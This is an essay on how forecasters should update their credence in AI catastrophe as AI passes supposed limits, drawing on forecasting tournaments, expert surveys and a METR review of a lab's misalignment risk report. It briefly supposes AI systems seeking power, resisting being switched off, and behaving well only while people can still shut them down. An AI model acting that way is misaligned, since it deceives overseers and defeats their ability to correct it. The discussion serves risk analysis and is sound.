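An event can refute less of an objection than it seems to. Someone who says that AI is safe because it can't do X is claiming both that AI can't do X and that it would have to do X to cause a catastrophe. When AI does X, only the first claim fails. How much the person's credence in catastrophe should rise depends on the second claim and on how much of their doubt rested on AI's inability to do X.

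### Things AI was never going to do

Some of Turing's opponents said that no machine would ever do anything really new. Mathematics is a good test of this because other people can check a new proof. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes how quickly language models improved at it. In 2023 they could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2024 they could barely solve any high-school competition problems. In 2025 they reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Early in 2026 they were solving open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, though a doubter could say that perhaps nobody had tried those. Later that year OpenAI's agents took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, among the most famous in mathematics, by proving that the equations of fluid flow can break down.

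Experts had thought such a result likely, but not so soon. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040.

Events have also gone against the claim that AI can't cope with unfamiliar problems. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched a reasoning test called ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, people could solve all of it and the leading models scored below 1%. In November ARC Prize verified a score of 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, using a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. The same model scored 70.3% on the standard setup.

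These results make it much harder to believe that AI progress has already stalled, one of the five common objections. They don't show that AI systems will seek power or that people will fail to stop them. A reader who always expected powerful AI, but was counting on people being able to switch it off, has little reason to change her credence in catastrophe.

### How the tournament's forecasts turned out

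The persuasion tournament of 2022 avoids the problem of hand-picked events, because its participants gave probabilities before anyone knew the answers. By September 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had been settled by events, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores them. On four measures of AI progress, the two groups had given these probabilities to what actually happened:

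| Result | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI, but the superforecasters underestimated it more. The specialists gave each of the four results two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. Together, the results probably favour the specialists by a ratio much closer to 4 to 1 than to the roughly 65 to 1 that comes from multiplying the four ratios. Multiplying would be right only if the results were independent, and rapid progress in language models lies behind all four, so the later results add much less than the first.

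It is also a ratio for the specialists' view of AI progress, not of extinction. Climate technology specialists had likewise predicted faster progress than the superforecasters did, but were less accurate. They expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the real figure was 0.01 million. Across all the settled questions, specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate. FRI found no significant correlation between people's accuracy on these questions and their estimates of long-term risk, although 38 questions are too few to rule out a modest one.

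A result can be very surprising without being much evidence of danger. A superforecaster who shared her group's forecasts would have given the Olympiad result a 2.3% chance and extinction from AI by 2100 a 0.38% chance. How far the result should raise her extinction estimate depends only on its likelihood ratio. If the ratio is 3, her estimate should rise to 1.1%. If it is 1, her estimate should stay at 0.38%, even though she had thought the odds against the result were more than 40 to 1. Her estimate could rise to at most 16.5% (0.38 divided by 2.3), and only if she had been certain that AI could not cause extinction without first reaching the gold-medal standard by 2025.

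### Whether people changed their minds

Since 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has regularly surveyed a panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June 2026, reports the results of the first question the institute asked them twice, which was how large AI's impact would be by 2040. Panellists answered on a scale that Silver devised, with credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Over nine months the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

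The gap between the two groups therefore halved, whereas eight weeks of argument had hardly changed the views of the sceptics and concerned participants in FRI's earlier project. The comparison is loose because the earlier participants were different people answering a harder question, about catastrophe. Most individuals on the panel moved little, with 74% staying within one level of their first answer, 15% going up by more than one level and 11% going down by more than one. The second survey closed on 11 May 2026, before the Millennium Prize result and the ARC-AGI-3 score.

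The same survey asked when AI would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. FRI gives no earlier answers for comparison.

Apparently no one has surveyed the same people about AI catastrophe before and after the results of 2026. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median AI specialist gave a 5% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2050, and 12% by 2100. In May and June 2026, the experts on the panel gave a similar event a 2% and 5% chance by those dates. The two groups are made up of different people, so the lower figures don't show that experts have become less worried. AI Impacts has repeated a large survey of AI researchers since 2016, but according to its *FAQ*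 the latest round was in 2024, before those results.

FRI has also begun asking four language models for the same forecasts, and in September 2026 their median was 12.3% by 2100. These forecasts could eventually show a trend, but FRI plans to use whichever models are most capable at the time, so the figure might change only because the models did.

The panel did estimate how much the pace of AI progress matters. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if progress to 2030 is slow and AI remains a capable assistant. The figure is 10% if progress is rapid and AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. Suppose one expert held both of these views and shared the median overall estimate of 5%. If events convinced her that progress would be rapid, her estimate should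 double to 10%. She would no longer accept the plateau objection, but she would still think a catastrophe of this kind very unlikely.

Patel's view of AI's future did change a great deal. Earlier in 2026 he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. On 13 November he wrote that he expected AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. He cited the mathematical results and signs that AI was speeding up AI research. METR, for instance, had spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that the company was progressing twice as fast on well-defined tasks as a year before, mostly because of its use of AI. Patel had also been debating the question for months, so argument may explain some of the change. He changed his mind about when superintelligence will arrive, which is a separate question from whether it will cause a catastrophe.

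Events did not refute Patel's own objection, either. For a year and a half he had argued that models are less productive than people expect because they lack basic learning abilities, and he repeated the point in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, eleven days after the essay. But he now thinks that AI research depends mostly on what models already do well, such as working persistently through well-defined problems and combining ideas from neighbouring fields. Models may therefore lack the abilities he described without this holding AI research back for long.

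Other people have seen the same events and still disagree. In a debate that Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance to an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, and Daniel Kokotajlo gave it more than 50%. They also disagreed about how well future AI systems will treat people, and no mathematical proof bears on that.

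### Objections that expire

Some objections are true when people make them but later become false. In October 2026 METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of safeguards or alignment training. It called the company's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

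The reason a risk is low determines what one should expect of the next model. Here are two invented models that are equally safe today:

| | Safe because it is weak | Safe because it is well aligned |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it could cause a catastrophe if it tried and nothing stopped it | 1% | 50% |
| Chance that it would try | 20% | 0.4% |
| Chance that safeguards would fail | 50% | 50% |
| Risk today | 0.1% | 0.1% |
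| Risk from a successor that certainly has the ability | 10% | 0.2% |

The last row assumes that alignment and safeguards stay as they are. They might improve, but METR's finding is no reason to expect that. A reader who accepts the review should have a low credence that Anthropic's models of July 2026 will cause a catastrophe, but should not extend that credence to much more capable models. A safe year while models are still weak is also little evidence that their successors will be safe, because that year was almost certain to be safe either way.

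Advocates can also read too much into events that refute an objection. Suppose someone is 90% sure that AI will gain a certain dangerous ability this century. She thinks there will be no catastrophe without it and a 10% chance of one with it. Her credence in a catastrophe this century is 9%, and when the ability arrives it rises only to 10%, because she already expected the ability to arrive. The rise would be larger if the ability came so early that people had no time to prepare. Her credence in a catastrophe within five years should rise much more. It should rise twentyfold if she had given the ability only a 5% chance of arriving early enough to cause a catastrophe in that period.

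Something like this may have happened to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists his estimate of the chance of doom as 46%. In September 2026 he warned of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). By November he put the chance of disaster at 50% if developers press ahead as fast as they can (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*). The two percentages are estimates of different things, so the four-point difference means little. He seems to have changed his view of when the danger will come far more than his view of how great it is.

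Researchers can ask people in advance what they will conclude if AI passes a supposed limit. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked biosecurity experts for the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic. The median answer was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models reached certain levels of ability. In July 2025 FRI announced that AI had crossed one important threshold early that year. Most of the experts had not expected this before 2030. An expert who had tied a higher estimate to that threshold could not then call it unimportant without contradicting an earlier answer.

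### When a new objection replaces an old one

After AI systems began to prove major theorems, the philosopher Toby Ord wrote that there was very little evidence that they could ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematics. Patel replied that one could make the same point by saying that AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem without being able to do either. Ord was writing about mathematics, but sceptics about AI catastrophe can also respond to a new AI ability by pointing to one that AI has not yet shown. To an advocate, this looks like the latest in a series of excuses, the first of which was that AI could not do four-digit sums.

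Yet giving a new reason is often what a reasonable person should do. Someone who loses one route to safety usually still has others, so they will naturally mention one of those next, and may have had it in mind all along. The replacement is sound if the person meets these conditions:

- They admit that the old objection has failed, and raise their credence by as much as it had been lowering it.
- They already gave the new objection some weight, or can explain what they have learned that makes it more plausible now.
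- The new objection is about something that a catastrophe would actually require.
- They can describe a result that would refute it.

Replacing a refuted objection with a new one is evasion if the person's credence in catastrophe never changes, or if the new objection is just whatever AI hasn't done yet. Every imperfect system has limits, so anyone who looks for one will find it, and finding one is not evidence of safety.

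Ord's point does well on the last condition, since mathematicians would notice if AI opened up an important new field. It does badly on the third condition as an objection to rapid AI progress. Patel argues that companies want methods that improve their models and care little about theory for its own sake, so AI could transform AI research without asking a profound question.

Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, handles AI's remaining limits well because he treats them as things to test and doesn't assume that AI will fail. He grants that AI now equals or beats the best humans at ordinary forecasting questions, then lists what it has not yet been shown to do, starting with conditional forecasts, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash.

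Even a sound replacement objection deserves less trust if the earlier ones failed. Suppose a sceptic names barriers that he expects AI not to cross within five years. You think he is equally likely to be a good judge, whose barriers hold 80% of the time, or a poor one, whose barriers hold 20% of the time, so you give his first barrier a 50% chance of holding. If AI crosses three in a row, the odds that he is a good judge fall to 1 to 64, and his fourth barrier has only about a 21% chance of holding. If one breakthrough let AI cross all three, they count as little more than one failure, and the fourth barrier's chance is higher than 21%.

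### Predictions of danger that fail

People who warn about AI also make predictions that fail, and the same conditions apply to them. By September 2026, four of the five prominent predictions settled in AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had missed their dates. These included Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021 and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists both men as putting the chance of doom at 10% or more.

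Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, judges the optimists about AI's abilities more favorably. He finds that over the previous 18 months, AI company leaders were only a little too optimistic, and nearly everyone else expected too little progress. Someone who expected the leaders' six-month promises to take six to 18 months would have forecast well. This is compatible with the ledger's results, because the ledger covers the most prominent predictions and counts one that comes true a few months late as a miss, just like one that never comes true.

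When a predicted date passes without a catastrophe, the person who named it has to lower her credence that one will happen. Suppose an advocate gives 30% to AI catastrophe before 2030, 20% to a later one and 50% to none at all. If 2030 arrives safely, her credence in catastrophe should fall from 50% to 20/70, or 28.6%. If she still says 50% and just moves the date, she is doing what she would criticise in a sceptic who always finds another objection.

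*A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* records that Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, two of the researchers behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress, moved their AGI forecasts later during 2025 and then earlier again in 2026. Everyone in that collection who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. Its author remarks that a Bayesian shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next revision. A forecaster who expects to follow the others should therefore revise their forecast now.

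Advocates also have to decide how much good news should lower their credence in catastrophe. Kokotajlo and Erdil disagreed about how much it matters that today's AI systems mostly seem fairly nice. An advocate can fairly answer that it matters little, since a system that wanted power might behave well for as long as people could still switch it off. But she must then ask how much hostile systems would have raised her credence. Suppose that before seeing how the systems behaved, she put the chance of catastrophe at 20% and the chance of openly hostile systems at 10%, and that seeing hostile ones would have raised her credence in catastrophe to 40%. By conservation of expected evidence, seeing friendly ones should lower it to 17.8%.
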